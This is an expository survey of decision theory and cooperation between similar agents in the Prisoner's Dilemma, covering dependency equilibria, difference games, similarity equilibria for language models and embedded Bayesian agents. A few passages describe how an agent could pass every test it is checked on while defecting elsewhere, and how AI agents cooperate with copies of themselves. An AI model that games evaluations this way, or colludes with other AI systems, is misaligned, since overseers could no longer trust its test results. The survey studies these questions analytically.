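Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, agrees with Ahmed that EDT and CDT conflict in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but argues that CDT gives the right answer. In his example, Alice and Sue are embezzling from the same employer, and each has authorised a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. Each then learns that she could change it to $1,000 for herself. They care only about money, will never meet again, and know little about how the other makes decisions.

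Alice regards herself as a typical embezzler, but she does not know what fraction of embezzlers would cooperate in her position. Her own choice is evidence about that fraction. If she cooperates, she should raise her estimate of it, and with it her estimate of the probability that Sue cooperates. Neal calculates that if Alice's knowledge of embezzlers is equivalent to having watched *n* of them choose, half of whom cooperated, the link is 1/(*n* + 1). For these sums of money, EDT recommends cooperating as long as *n* is below about 1,000.

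For Anna and Ben, by contrast, the link must exceed 1/2, so the same calculation requires *n* to be less than one. If Anna thinks every possible fraction of cooperators is equally likely, which corresponds to an *n* of 2, the link is 1/3 and she should defect even under EDT. To get above 1/2, she would have to believe that people like her nearly all choose the same way, without knowing which way. For example, if she thought that either 90 percent or 10 percent of them cooperate, with equal probability, the link would be 0.64. A general feeling that other people are much like oneself therefore supports cooperation only when cooperating means giving up very little compared with what the other player can give.

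Neal argues that Alice should defect even when the link is strong enough, because Sue's choice predicts what Mary or any other embezzler will do just as well as it predicts what Alice will do. He compares the situation to an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the opaque box contains the million if most people in some population take one box. An individual's choice is evidence about the population, but he hopes most readers will find it clear that she should take both boxes.

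Neal also points out that if embezzlers are paired at random, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet a cooperator, so cooperators get $1,000 less on average. Cooperators can get more on average only if embezzlers belong to groups with different rates of cooperation and each meets a partner from her own group. Even then, he argues, Alice should defect, because she can't choose her group. He attributes any remaining discomfort to a moral intuition that conflicts with the assumption that the players care nothing for each other.

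Much of this depends on the players knowing little about how the other decides, and the effect of learning more would depend on what they learned. If Alice knew exactly what fraction of embezzlers cooperate, she would learn nothing about Sue from her own choice, and EDT and CDT would both recommend defecting. If instead she knew that Sue reasons step by step as she does, Sue's choice would be a prediction about Alice and not about Mary. The comparison with the impersonal problem would then fail. The argument from random pairing would also fail, since cooperators would always meet cooperators. The dominance argument would still apply, but Neal's reasons for preferring it to the evidential argument would be much weaker.

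Neal's own treatment of Newcomb's problem also changes at that point. He thinks a predictor can be nearly perfect only by simulating the participant's thoughts, in which case she can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulation. If she takes one box, there is an even chance that she causes the million to be there and an even chance that she only gives up $1,000, so even CDT favours one box, by $499,500. This does not obviously help two selfish copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because Neal's calculation counts only the money the real participant receives, even if the simulation is the one choosing. Anna and her copy each want the money for themselves, and neither can cause herself to receive it by cooperating.

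Neal extends the argument to voting. Suppose a referendum passes only if more than half of those eligible vote yes, and a selfish supporter knows that her single vote will almost certainly make no difference. If she regards herself as typical, her decision to vote is evidence that the measure will pass, so EDT may recommend voting when CDT does not. (For people who care about their fellow citizens there is less of a puzzle, because the total benefit grows with the size of the electorate as the chance of casting the deciding vote shrinks.)

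Neal then changes the example to make the evidential reasoning look worse. A voter who supports the liberal candidate is both tolerant, which inclines people to be liberal, and conscientious, which inclines them to be conservative. She believes that her decision whether to vote is evidence of what other conscientious people will do, but not of what anyone else will do. Voting would then be evidence of a high turnout among people who mostly support the other candidate, so under EDT she should stay at home to avoid the bad news. Neal finds this bizarre. A committed evidential reasoner could accept the conclusion, but the case suggests that evidential arguments for voting appeal to people partly because they already approve of voting.

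### Dependency equilibria

So far Anna's estimates have concerned only her own decision. A solution for the whole game must also account for Ben's. Spohn (2007) proposed one in *Dependency Equilibria*, after setting the idea aside for more than twenty years because he doubted that it made sense.

A dependency equilibrium is a set of probabilities for every combination of the players' actions. These probabilities determine what each player should expect the other to do, given each of her own actions. They form an equilibrium if every action that a player might take has the highest expected payoff conditional on taking it. The players' choices can be statistically dependent, unlike in a Nash equilibrium.

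Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an equilibrium in Spohn's sense. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 0.99 and both defect with probability 0.01. Given that Anna cooperates, Ben is certain to cooperate and she gets 2. Given that she defects, he is certain to defect and she gets 1. This is not yet an equilibrium, because she sometimes defects even though she gets less by defecting. But as the 0.01 shrinks towards zero, these payoffs stay the same, and in the limit she never defects. Spohn defines the equilibrium through such limits because one cannot otherwise say what Ben would do given an action that Anna is certain not to take.

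There is a continuous range of other equilibria between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. For any *x* between 0 and 1, there is one in which each player cooperates with probability *x* and expects a payoff of 1 + *x*. Ben cooperates with probability (1 + *x*)/2 if Anna does and *x*/2 if she doesn't. The link is therefore exactly 1/2, the level at which an evidential reasoner is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

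The economist Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, an older concept, also lets choices depend on each other but rules out cooperation here. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator privately tells each player what to do, and neither gains by disobeying. If the mediator tells Anna to cooperate and she concludes that Ben will cooperate with probability 0.9, she gets 1.8 on average by obeying and 2.8 by disobeying. Aumann's test keeps the probability that Ben cooperates the same when she considers disobeying, while Spohn's lets it change with her action.

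Spohn acknowledges that this looks like "causal nonsense", as if each choice influenced the other. He answers that two things can be correlated because they share a cause. *Dependency Equilibria*, an undated manuscript by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus that develops the theory, gives the example of the original two prisoners, whose long history of committing crimes together may have shaped both their minds before the police separated them. This explains how the correlation could arise, but it does not answer causal decision theorists, who never denied that choices can be correlated. Anna also still faces the tickle objection if she can observe how those years affected her.

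A more practical difficulty is that many outcomes qualify as dependency equilibria. Spohn proved a result resembling the "folk theorems" for repeated games, which show that almost any reasonable outcome can be an equilibrium if the players meet often enough. He showed that any combination of actions that gives every player at least as much as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, even if the players meet only once. The proof generalises the example above. Each player is almost certain of the chosen combination, and the small remaining probability follows the Nash equilibrium. A player who does her part expects the chosen payoff. If she does anything else, she expects the others to play the Nash equilibrium, against which she can't get more than her Nash payoff. Her beliefs therefore discourage her from deviating, as the threat of punishment does in a repeated game.

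Spohn and colleagues strengthen the theorem by proving that any combination at least as good for everyone as some dependency equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium. They also prove that no player in a dependency equilibrium can expect less than she could guarantee herself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee herself 1. This rules out an equilibrium in which one player is always exploited, cooperating and getting 0, but it doesn't rule out mutual defection.

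Dependency equilibria can have bad outcomes in some games. Suppose two players get 2 each if they both choose High, 1 each if they both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently. In one family of dependency equilibria, each player is certain that the other will do the opposite of whatever she does. Each therefore expects to get nothing whichever option she chooses, and has no reason to change. The beliefs and actions in a dependency equilibrium are consistent with each other, but this does not show that anyone should hold those beliefs. Players who chose the equilibrium that is best for everyone would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the definition of dependency equilibrium does not include a rule for choosing it. Treutlein extends the theorem to players who do not know each other's goals, where the range of possible compromises makes it harder to choose an equilibrium.

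Al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2015), in *Evidential Equilibria*, start from psychology. They give each player a "social projection function", a rule that maps her own strategy to what she expects the others to do. If her expectation is the same whatever she does, she is reasoning causally. If the function returns her own strategy, she expects everyone to choose as she does, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma she cooperates. In an evidential equilibrium, everyone does what is best given these expectations. The expectations may be false, but if they are true, the equilibrium is "consistent". According to Spohn and colleagues, consistent evidential equilibria for two players are essentially the same as dependency equilibria.

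The two theories differ mainly in purpose. Spohn wanted to show that cooperating can be rational. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami regard evidential reasoning as a mental shortcut that is often useful but not a valid form of inference, and they use it to explain why people cooperate, vote and contribute to public goods. Their equilibria allow false expectations, so two players can both cooperate because each overestimates the link between their choices, or one can cooperate while the other exploits her.

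### Do people reason this way?

If people cooperate because they treat their choice as evidence about the other player's, they should stop once they know what the other player has chosen. Their own choice is then no longer evidence about the other player's, so defecting is better under EDT as well as CDT. In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) tested this with eighty Princeton undergraduates, who played a series of games on computers against a different opponent each time. Each Prisoner's Dilemma came up three times: once with the opponent's choice hidden, once after the student learned that the opponent had cooperated, and once after the student learned that the opponent had defected.

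| What the student knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The opponent had defected | 3% |
| The opponent had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the opponent's choice | 37% |

Students cooperated with a known cooperator less than half as often as with someone whose choice they did not know. Kindness or a wish to return favours cannot explain this, because either would lead people to cooperate most with a known cooperator. Averaging over the two possibilities cannot explain it either, because that would give a cooperation rate between 3 and 16 percent. Because the same students faced all three versions of the game, they must have cooperated without knowing the opponent's choice in at least 18 percent of the games in which they would have defected on learning that choice, whatever it was.

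Evidential reasoning predicts this pattern, but Shafir and Tversky explained it differently. They thought that people facing uncertainty often fail to work through what they would do in each possible case. A student who doesn't consider separately what to do if the other player has cooperated and if she has defected will not notice that defecting is better in both cases, and may be drawn to the outcome that is best for the pair. Other psychologists have reproduced the pattern with a model in which people judge each option from a small sample of its possible results. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that people follow the dominance argument, but it does not establish what the cooperators were thinking. The defection rate was still 63 percent when players did not know the opponent's choice.

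Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested more directly whether people act to produce good news. They had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercising. Some believed that tolerating the cold for longer after exercise was a sign of a healthy heart, and others believed that tolerating it for less time was. Their tolerance tended to change in the direction they thought was healthy, although they knew that holding an arm in cold water does nothing for the heart.

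Most of the students denied having tried to change the result, which fits the tickle objection well. A longer time in the water is reassuring only to someone who thinks her body produced it. If she notices that she is holding out to get a good result, that explains the longer time better than a healthy heart does. The students could treat their times as good news because they did not notice, or did not admit, that their own effort had lengthened them. Ahmed's deliberating player does not need to deceive herself in this way, because she knows why she is cooperating and still does not know what the other player will conclude.

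In the second experiment, students imagined supporting one of two parties in an election. Some read that turnout among the parties' own supporters would decide the result, and others read that voters with no party would decide it. One vote could not plausibly affect the result in either version, but only students who read the first version could take their own decision to vote as a sign that their party's other supporters would turn out and win. More of those students said they would vote.

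The comparison isolates the evidential link better than Fischer's experiment does, since the burden of voting and the chance of affecting the result were the same for both groups. But it measured only what students said they would do in an imaginary election, and they could say they would vote without giving up the time to do it.

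## Cooperating on a signal of similarity

So far Anna has had to guess how much Ben resembles her. Suppose instead that both receive a similarity signal before they choose. This is information, often a single number, about how similarly they make decisions. Anna still can't see what Ben chooses or how he reaches his choice. The signal might come from a mediator who has tested them both, or two programs might learn that they share a code base.

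A credible signal can help Anna in two ways. First, she can learn from it how strong the evidential link is, which helps only if she is willing to treat her own choice as evidence about Ben's. Second, Ben can react to it. If the signal depends on how Anna is disposed to decide, and Ben's choice depends on the signal, then Anna makes Ben less cooperative by becoming less cooperative herself. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) modelled this second effect in a "difference game" in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*.

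Their model requires much less information than programs that read each other's source code. Two such programs form a program equilibrium if neither player gains by submitting a different one. The exact-copy program and the proof search described earlier both cooperate in such an equilibrium. So does a program that simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move, provided it sometimes cooperates without simulating, since otherwise two of them would simulate each other for ever. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that the exact-copy program needs to see the opponent's full code, which must also match its own word for word. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament for such programs, analysing code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Researchers have since tested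 language models on these games, as in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). A neural network that read its opponent's weights would usually have to take in a network as large as itself, whereas in a difference game it takes in one number.

### The difference game

Anna and Ben each have an agent that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma for them. In the simplest version, the game has three steps:

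1. Anna and Ben each submit a threshold, which is the largest difference at which their agent will cooperate.
2. Each agent receives a reading equal to the distance between the two thresholds plus some random noise.
3. Each agent cooperates if its reading is no higher than its own threshold, and otherwise defects.

Oesterheld and colleagues use payoffs of 4 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, rather than by 2 as in the table used so far. Each agent's noise is independent of the other's and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

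Suppose Anna submits 1/2 and Ben submits 3/4. The thresholds are 1/4 apart, so each reading is 1/4 plus noise. Anna's agent cooperates if its noise is at most 1/4, which has probability 1/4. Ben's cooperates if its noise is at most 1/2, which has probability 1/2.

A player's expected payoff is the probability that her own agent defects plus three times the probability that the other agent cooperates. Anna expects 2.25 and Ben expects 1.25. Each would do better by matching the other's threshold. If Ben lowered his to 1/2, both agents would cooperate half the time and he would expect 2. If Anna instead raised hers to 3/4, both agents would cooperate three quarters of the time and she would expect 2.5.

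Suppose both submit 1, so that both agents always cooperate and each player gets 3. Anna can make her agent defect more often only by lowering her threshold. If she lowers it by 0.1, both agents' readings rise by 0.1. Her agent's threshold is now 0.1 lower, so it cooperates with probability 0.8. The threshold of Ben's agent is still 1, so it cooperates with probability 0.9. Anna gains 0.2 from her agent's defections and loses 0.3 from those of Ben's, which leaves her with 2.9. Raising her threshold above Ben's would not help her either. Her agent would behave as before, because its reading and threshold would rise together, but Ben's agent would read hers as less similar and defect more often.

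With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, Anna would gain 0.2 and lose 0.2, because the probability that Ben's agent cooperates falls half as fast as the probability that hers does. An evidential reasoner with these payoffs is also indifferent when the evidential link is one half. Mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium because Anna does not gain by deviating, but she does not lose either. Even if she lowered her threshold to 1/2, so that her agent always defected and Ben's cooperated half the time, she would still expect 2, while Ben would expect only 0.5. If cooperating gave the other player less than twice what the cooperator gave up, she would gain by lowering her threshold, and only mutual defection would be stable.

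Full cooperation is one equilibrium among many. In the paper's example, any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium where the agents cooperate with a probability equal to the threshold. Both players can also submit thresholds of 0 or less, in which case their agents always defect.

More noise alone does not prevent cooperation. If the noise ranged from 0 to 10, thresholds of 10 would work just as thresholds of 1 do now. The shape of the noise matters more. If it follows a bell curve and the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, shared thresholds are stable only up to the peak of the curve, so the agents cooperate at most half the time. If the noise has no upper limit, no equilibrium of this game has both agents always cooperating, whatever the payoffs.

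### Signals that a defector can fake

The reading deters Anna from lowering her threshold because it changes when her policy does. Suppose instead that each agent wore a tag with a number from 1 to 100, chosen by its owner, and saw only the other's tag. Anna could keep her tag and switch to defecting without Ben's agent noticing, so in every equilibrium both agents defect. (Simulated populations of tagged agents do sometimes keep up some cooperation, but only because new cooperative tags keep appearing as defectors exploit the old ones.)

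Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove a more general result for programs that receive partial information about each other. If each player can make her program take any action without changing the information the other program receives about it, then, leaving randomisation aside, the equilibria produce the same outcomes as in the original game. Information about a program therefore supports cooperation only if it reveals something about what the program will do. For example, if Ben's agent receives only the results of Anna's agent on a list of test cases, Anna's agent can pass every test and defect in any situation that is not on the list. In Prisoner's Dilemma simulations with a fixed set of programs, Duclaux and colleagues found that cooperation rose as the programs received more information about each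 other, with narrow exceptions.

A signal of similarity can support cooperation even if players sometimes manage to manipulate it. Oesterheld and colleagues consider players who try to force the other agent's reading to 0 and sometimes succeed. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player who always defects gets 3 when the attempt succeeds and 1 when it fails, compared with 2 from mutual cooperation. Full cooperation can therefore remain an equilibrium as long as attempts succeed no more than half the time.

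### The folk theorem for difference games

A player's minimax payoff is the most she can secure against someone determined to hold her payoff down. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is 1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any outcome that gives both players at least their minimax payoffs, there is some signal that makes it an equilibrium of the difference game. No signal can make any other outcome an equilibrium, because a player can always secure her minimax payoff by submitting a policy that ignores the signal.

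The theorem covers any two-player game with finitely many actions. Players must be able to submit any threshold policy, which uses one strategy for readings up to a threshold and another for readings above it. In the proof, each player's policy plays her part of the target outcome when the reading is 0 and holds the other player to the minimax payoff when it is 1. The signal reads 0 if both players submit these policies and 1 otherwise. A yes-or-no signal is therefore enough to support every outcome that programs can support by reading each other's full code.

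But the theorem also allows signals that don't measure similarity in any ordinary sense. For example, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, it permits an equilibrium in which Anna always cooperates and Ben cooperates two thirds of the time, which gives them expected payoffs of 4/3 and 7/3 respectively. The signal used in the proof is 0 for these two different policies but 1 for two copies of Anna's policy.

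A second theorem excludes such cases by restricting the game and the signal. The game must be symmetric, and each payoff must split into a part that depends on one player's action and a part that depends on the other's, as Anna's and Ben's do. The signal must treat the players alike, and no policy may look more similar to a different policy than to a copy of itself. Each player must also be able to take any action while looking as different as possible from the other. Under these conditions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. Roughly, if one player got less, she could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

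The result fails if players who cooperate must also decide who gets the larger share of a bonus, because their payoffs no longer split in this way. It also does not guarantee that players will reach the best equilibrium, since mutual defection is still an equilibrium under any signal.

### Learning to use the signal

The 2023 experiments tested whether neural networks could learn such policies. Each network had about 9,000 parameters, tiny by current standards. Oesterheld and colleagues made cooperation itself hard to learn. A network had to turn ten input numbers into three output numbers, and its output counted as more cooperative the closer it was to one target function and the further it was from another. Each network scored −1 if both fully cooperated and −5 if both fully defected. Each also received a noisy measure of how differently the two networks behaved. Training then alternated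 between the networks, adjusting each to score higher against the other's current version.

In 26 runs that started from random networks, none reached a cooperative equilibrium, and the average payoff was −5.26. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against randomly generated opponents. This taught the networks to cooperate at low readings and defect at high ones. The networks then trained against each other, and 26 of the 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, and the two players' payoffs differed by only about 0.04 on average.

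The random networks failed because cooperating with similar agents benefits an agent only if the other already does the same. Defecting is always better against an opponent that ignores the signal, so training does not push either network to start cooperating. The first stage of training started the cooperation and produced much of it. The networks cooperated almost fully after this stage, then less once they trained against each other. A learning method that anticipates how the opponent will learn sometimes produced cooperation without the first stage, but the same settings could fail with a different random starting point. The experiments show that some cooperation can survive self-interested learning, but not that such learning reliably produces it.

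Oesterheld and colleagues took the signal as given. The later paper *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that reason about similar agents by predicting their own behaviour. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues computed similarity scores from language models' answers to test questions. Most of the models they tested cooperated more when told that the score was high. They proposed a new kind of equilibrium to describe the reasoning behind this cooperation.

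### The similarity equilibrium

This model has no thresholds or submitted policies. It takes a symmetric game and adds a number *s*ᵢⱼ between 0 and 1 for each pair of players. This is the probability, from player *i*'s point of view, that player *j* would make the same switch if *i* switched to another strategy. Suppose everyone plays a strategy *x* and player *i* considers switching to *y*. She assumes that each other player *j* also switches to *y* with probability *s*ᵢⱼ and otherwise stays with *x*. If no player expects to gain from any such switch, then everyone playing *x* is a similarity equilibrium. In symbols, for every player *i* and every alternative *y*,

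*u*ᵢ(*x*, …, *x*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*y* for player *i*, and *s*ᵢⱼ*y* + (1 − *s*ᵢⱼ)*x* for every other player *j*).

If every similarity is 0, nobody follows a switch, so the condition is that everyone playing *x* is a Nash equilibrium. If every similarity is 1, everyone follows, so *x* must be the best strategy for all of them to share, which is the condition that Hofstadter's superrational players satisfy.

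Suppose Anna and Ben both plan to defect, and each has similarity *s* to the other. If Anna switches to cooperating, she gets 2 if Ben follows and 0 if he doesn't, for an average of 2*s*. That is more than her current 1 only if *s* is above 1/2. If both plan to cooperate and she switches to defecting, she gets 1 if he follows and 3 if he doesn't, for an average of 3 − 2*s*. That is more than her current 2 only if *s* is below 1/2. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only similarity equilibrium when *s* is above 1/2, and mutual defection is the only one when *s* is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, any shared probability of cooperating is an equilibrium. The similarity score corresponds to the evidential link, not to the probability that the players match, for which the threshold was 3/4. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 5 instead of 2, a similarity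 of 1/5 is enough.

Similarity can also select between Nash equilibria. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 5 each if both hunt a stag, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and anyone who hunts a hare gets 3. "Both hunt stag" and "both hunt hare" are Nash equilibria. If the similarity is above 3/5, a hare hunter expects more than 3 from switching to stag, so only "both hunt stag" remains.

### How numbers weaken the link

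Kundu and colleagues also limit how much players can lose by not being exact copies. Let *R* be the difference between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. In any similarity equilibrium, she gets at least what the best shared strategy would give her, minus

*R* × (1 − the product of her similarities to all the other players).

The product is the probability that everyone follows her if she switches to the best shared strategy. If they all follow, she gets its full payoff, and if they don't, she gets at worst *R* less. In equilibrium she does not gain by switching, so her payoff must be at least the probability-weighted average of these two payoffs. The bound on total welfare is the sum of these individual bounds. For Anna and Ben with a similarity of 0.9, *R* is 3, so the bound guarantees each of them at least 1.7. They get 2, because 0.9 is well above the threshold for cooperation.

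The guarantee weakens quickly as the group grows. If a player has a similarity of 0.9 to each of ten others, the probability that all ten follow her is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The bound then allows her to lose up to 65 percent of *R*.

The size of this loss depends on the game. In Wolf's button game, one person who pushes ruins the outcome for everyone who holds back, so the similarities multiply. If everyone plans to push, a player gains by holding back only if her similarity to each of the others is above about 0.89, the same figure as before. In the public goods game, each contribution helps regardless of the others, so the similarities add up. With three players and a pot that grows by half, everyone contributing is stable if each player's similarities to the other two sum to at least 1. With eleven players and the same growth, an average similarity of about 0.63 is enough.

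Multiplying the similarities also assumes that the other players choose independently of one another whether to follow or stay. If the ten others were copies of a single program, they would probably all follow or all stay, and the probability that all ten follow would be close to 0.9.

### Games with no similarity equilibrium

Every symmetric game with finitely many players and actions has a Nash equilibrium in which everyone plays the same strategy, if players may randomise. But at similarities strictly between 0 and 1, some games have no similarity equilibrium. Kundu and colleagues' example is a version of rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 2 for a win, −2 for a loss and 1 to each player for a tie. If both plan to play rock, Anna can switch to paper. She gets 1 if Ben follows and 2 if he doesn't, so she gains on average. Randomising doesn't produce an equilibrium either, because the players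 then tie only some of the time and average less than 1. Anna would do better by choosing at least one of the actions she is mixing for certain, since Ben would sometimes follow and produce a tie.

The Traveler's Dilemma lacks a stable shared price only at some levels of similarity. Two sellers each name a whole-number price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, each seller gets that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. At any shared price above 2, a seller gains by undercutting by 1 if the similarity is below 1/2. At a shared price of 2, a seller gains by raising the price to 5 if the similarity is above 2/5. Between 2/5 and 1/2, therefore, no shared price is stable, and randomising does not produce a stable outcome either. Above 2/3, the only equilibrium is for both sellers to charge 5.

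Similarity equilibria always exist in symmetric two-player games with two actions or of common interest, provided both players have the same similarity to each other. In other cases, the theory may make no prediction at the intermediate similarity scores that real agents are likely to have.

### Why causal decision theorists accept only one of the models

In the difference game, Anna submits her threshold before the agents take their readings. Lowering it raises the reading that Ben's agent receives, which causes his agent to defect more often. A causal decision theorist can accept this reasoning and submit a high threshold if Ben does.

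In the similarity equilibrium, the score is fixed before Anna chooses, and Ben never learns whether she switched. If Anna is a causal decision theorist, she therefore holds Ben's strategy fixed when she considers changing her own, which amounts to setting every similarity to 0. She defects even if the score is 1. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibrium concept seems to require some evidential reasoning. They offer it mainly as a description of how language models decide, and do not try to settle whether an ideally rational agent would decide that way.

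The causal argument for the difference game applies only to the choice of threshold, not to what the agent does afterwards. If Anna's agent could reconsider once both agents have their readings, it would face the original Prisoner's Dilemma and gain 1 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the people who submit the policies as the players and assuming that the agents carry out those policies.

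## Agents that predict themselves along with others

Agents in the difference game receive a reading of how different they are, and the language models in Kundu and colleagues' experiments received a similarity score. An agent without such a signal would have to work out for itself how similar it is to its partner. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues, mostly at Google, describes how an agent could do this by predicting its own behaviour along with everything else it predicts.

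### Learning from one's own actions

An ordinary Bayesian learner assigns a prior probability to each of its hypotheses about its surroundings and revises these probabilities based on what it observes. It does not treat its own choice of action as evidence about its surroundings. Meulemans and colleagues propose an "embedded Bayesian agent", which has hypotheses about whole "universes". A universe describes how the agent itself and everything else behave, including any other agents. In each round, the agent revises its beliefs first on the action it takes and then on what it observes.

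Suppose Anna thinks two universes are equally likely. In one, she and Ben each cooperate with probability 0.9. In the other, each cooperates with probability 0.1. Their choices are independent within each universe. If Anna were an ordinary learner, she would keep only the part of each hypothesis about Ben and expect him to cooperate with probability 0.5 whatever she did. If she is an embedded agent, supposing that she cooperates makes the first universe nine times as likely as the second, so she expects Ben to cooperate with probability 0.82. Supposing that she defects lowers this to 0.18. The evidential link is the difference, 0.64, although neither player influences the other in either universe.

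This link exists only because Anna's beliefs about herself are connected to her beliefs about Ben. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the two sets of beliefs start out independent, an embedded agent acts exactly as an ordinary learner would.

The agent is designed to follow a form of EDT. A causal decision theorist could hold the same beliefs about universes but revise them only on observations. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential version because it can lead to cooperation, and because current AI models that predict sequences estimate this kind of conditional probability. They also argue that CDT suits an agent that acts on a system from outside, whereas an embedded agent's deliberation is part of the system it is predicting. This argument would probably not have persuaded Lewis, who already granted that one partner's choice can be evidence of the other's.

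### A partner who may be a copy

Let *c* be Anna's credence that Ben is an exact copy of her. If he is not, he decides independently and cooperates with probability *q*. The probability that he cooperates is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*q* if she cooperates and (1 − *c*)*q* if she defects. The link is the difference between these two probabilities, which is *c*. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, she should therefore cooperate when *c* exceeds 1/2, whatever *q* is. For example, if *c* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.3, she expects 1.44 from cooperating and 1.24 from defecting.

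She can learn about *c* by playing repeatedly. Meulemans and colleagues analyse a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player cares only about the current round, so fear of retaliation gives neither a reason to cooperate. Before the first round, Anna has credence *α* that Ben has the same policy as she does, whatever that is. Otherwise, she thinks, his policy is an independent draw from the same pool as hers. None of the policies randomise. Let *m* be the prior probability that a policy from the pool would have made the choices she has seen so far. As long as the two players have matched in every round,

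*c* = *α* / (*α* + (1 − *α*)*m*).

Before any play, *m* is 1, so *c* equals *α*. A copy is certain to match her, so each match raises *c* unless an independent partner was also certain to match her.

Suppose Anna and Ben are copies with the same beliefs, but neither knows it. If *α* is below 1/2, both defect in the first round. Suppose also that a fifth of the policies in the pool always defect against a defector, and that each round of mutual defection rules out half of the rest.

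| Rounds of mutual defection so far | *c* if *α* = 0.25 | *c* if *α* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Many | (they now cooperate) | 0.36 |

With an *α* of 0.25, they defect for three rounds and cooperate from the fourth. If half of the remaining policies that don't always defect cooperate in that round, *c* jumps to 0.87, because mutual cooperation rules out the other half as well as all the permanent defectors. With an *α* of 0.1, *c* never gets above 0.36 and they defect forever, although they are exact copies. Two unrelated players who always defect would produce the same record, and Anna thinks such players are too common. For cooperation to start, *α* must exceed *m*/(1 + *m*), where *m* is the share of policies that never stop defecting against a defector. In this example, that threshold is 1/6.

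A mismatch has a much larger effect than a match. Exact copies that have seen the same things can't choose differently, so a single mismatch reduces *c* to zero and Anna defects from then on. She would react less severely if her hypotheses included near-copies. If a near-copy matches her 95 percent of the time and an independent partner half the time, a mismatch divides the odds that Ben is a near-copy by ten.

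An ordinary learner can reach the same behaviour through a false belief. Meulemans and colleagues give such a learner a prior credence of *α* that its action causes its partner to do the same. It cooperates under exactly the same condition as the embedded agent. Both agents' beliefs predict matching choices, so observing those choices can't show which belief is right.

### Subjective and shared equilibria

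Anna and Ben can therefore settle into mutual cooperation, which is not a Nash equilibrium of the single round they care about. Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives to Nash equilibrium.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each player's policy is the best one given her own beliefs about universes, with her own actions counting as evidence. Those beliefs must also give the correct probabilities for everything the players actually do and see. This requirement doesn't settle what she believes about actions she never takes, so the definition covers those actions with the same kind of limit as Spohn's dependency equilibria. If Anna and Ben each believe that the other would match a defection, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a game played only once.

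An embedded equilibrium replaces these private beliefs with a shared probability distribution over the universes that the players' situation allows. The players also know each other's policies. The distribution might reflect kinship, for instance, or a designer's decision to run the same program in both positions. When Anna considers an action that her policy never takes, she uses the distribution to judge what the action would reveal about Ben.

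| Equilibrium | What Anna assumes about Ben when she considers an unused action | Can both cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | His policy stays the same | No |
| Subjective embedded | Whatever her own beliefs imply | Yes, if each believes the other would defect too |
| Embedded | Whatever the shared distribution implies | Yes, if it links their choices strongly enough |

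Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but some subjective equilibria lead to play that no embedded equilibrium produces. This difference does not arise for ordinary learners in repeated games. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that every subjective equilibrium, as they define it, leads to the same play as some Nash equilibrium.

Kalai and Lehrer also proved that ordinary Bayesian learners in a repeated game eventually play something close to a Nash equilibrium, under a condition called a "grain of truth". Meulemans and colleagues prove a similar result for embedded agents who know their own payoffs, see all past moves and always choose the best policy given their beliefs. For any margin *ε* above zero, there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − *ε*, the agents play a subjective embedded equilibrium of the remaining game, except that their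 predictions may be off by up to *ε*. If the agents all start with identical beliefs, their play also approaches that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

The theorem requires each agent to give the true universe a positive prior probability, which is the grain of truth, and to give a positive probability to every possible sequence of moves, including its own. Without the second condition, an agent could not work out what some of its actions would indicate.

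Accurate predictions need not lead to good outcomes. Both columns of the table of credences are consistent with the theorem, and in one of them the copies defect forever. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) similarly warns that ordinary learners that converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium need not cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because always defecting is also an equilibrium. Their priors help determine which equilibrium they reach.

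### Why the grain of truth is hard to supply

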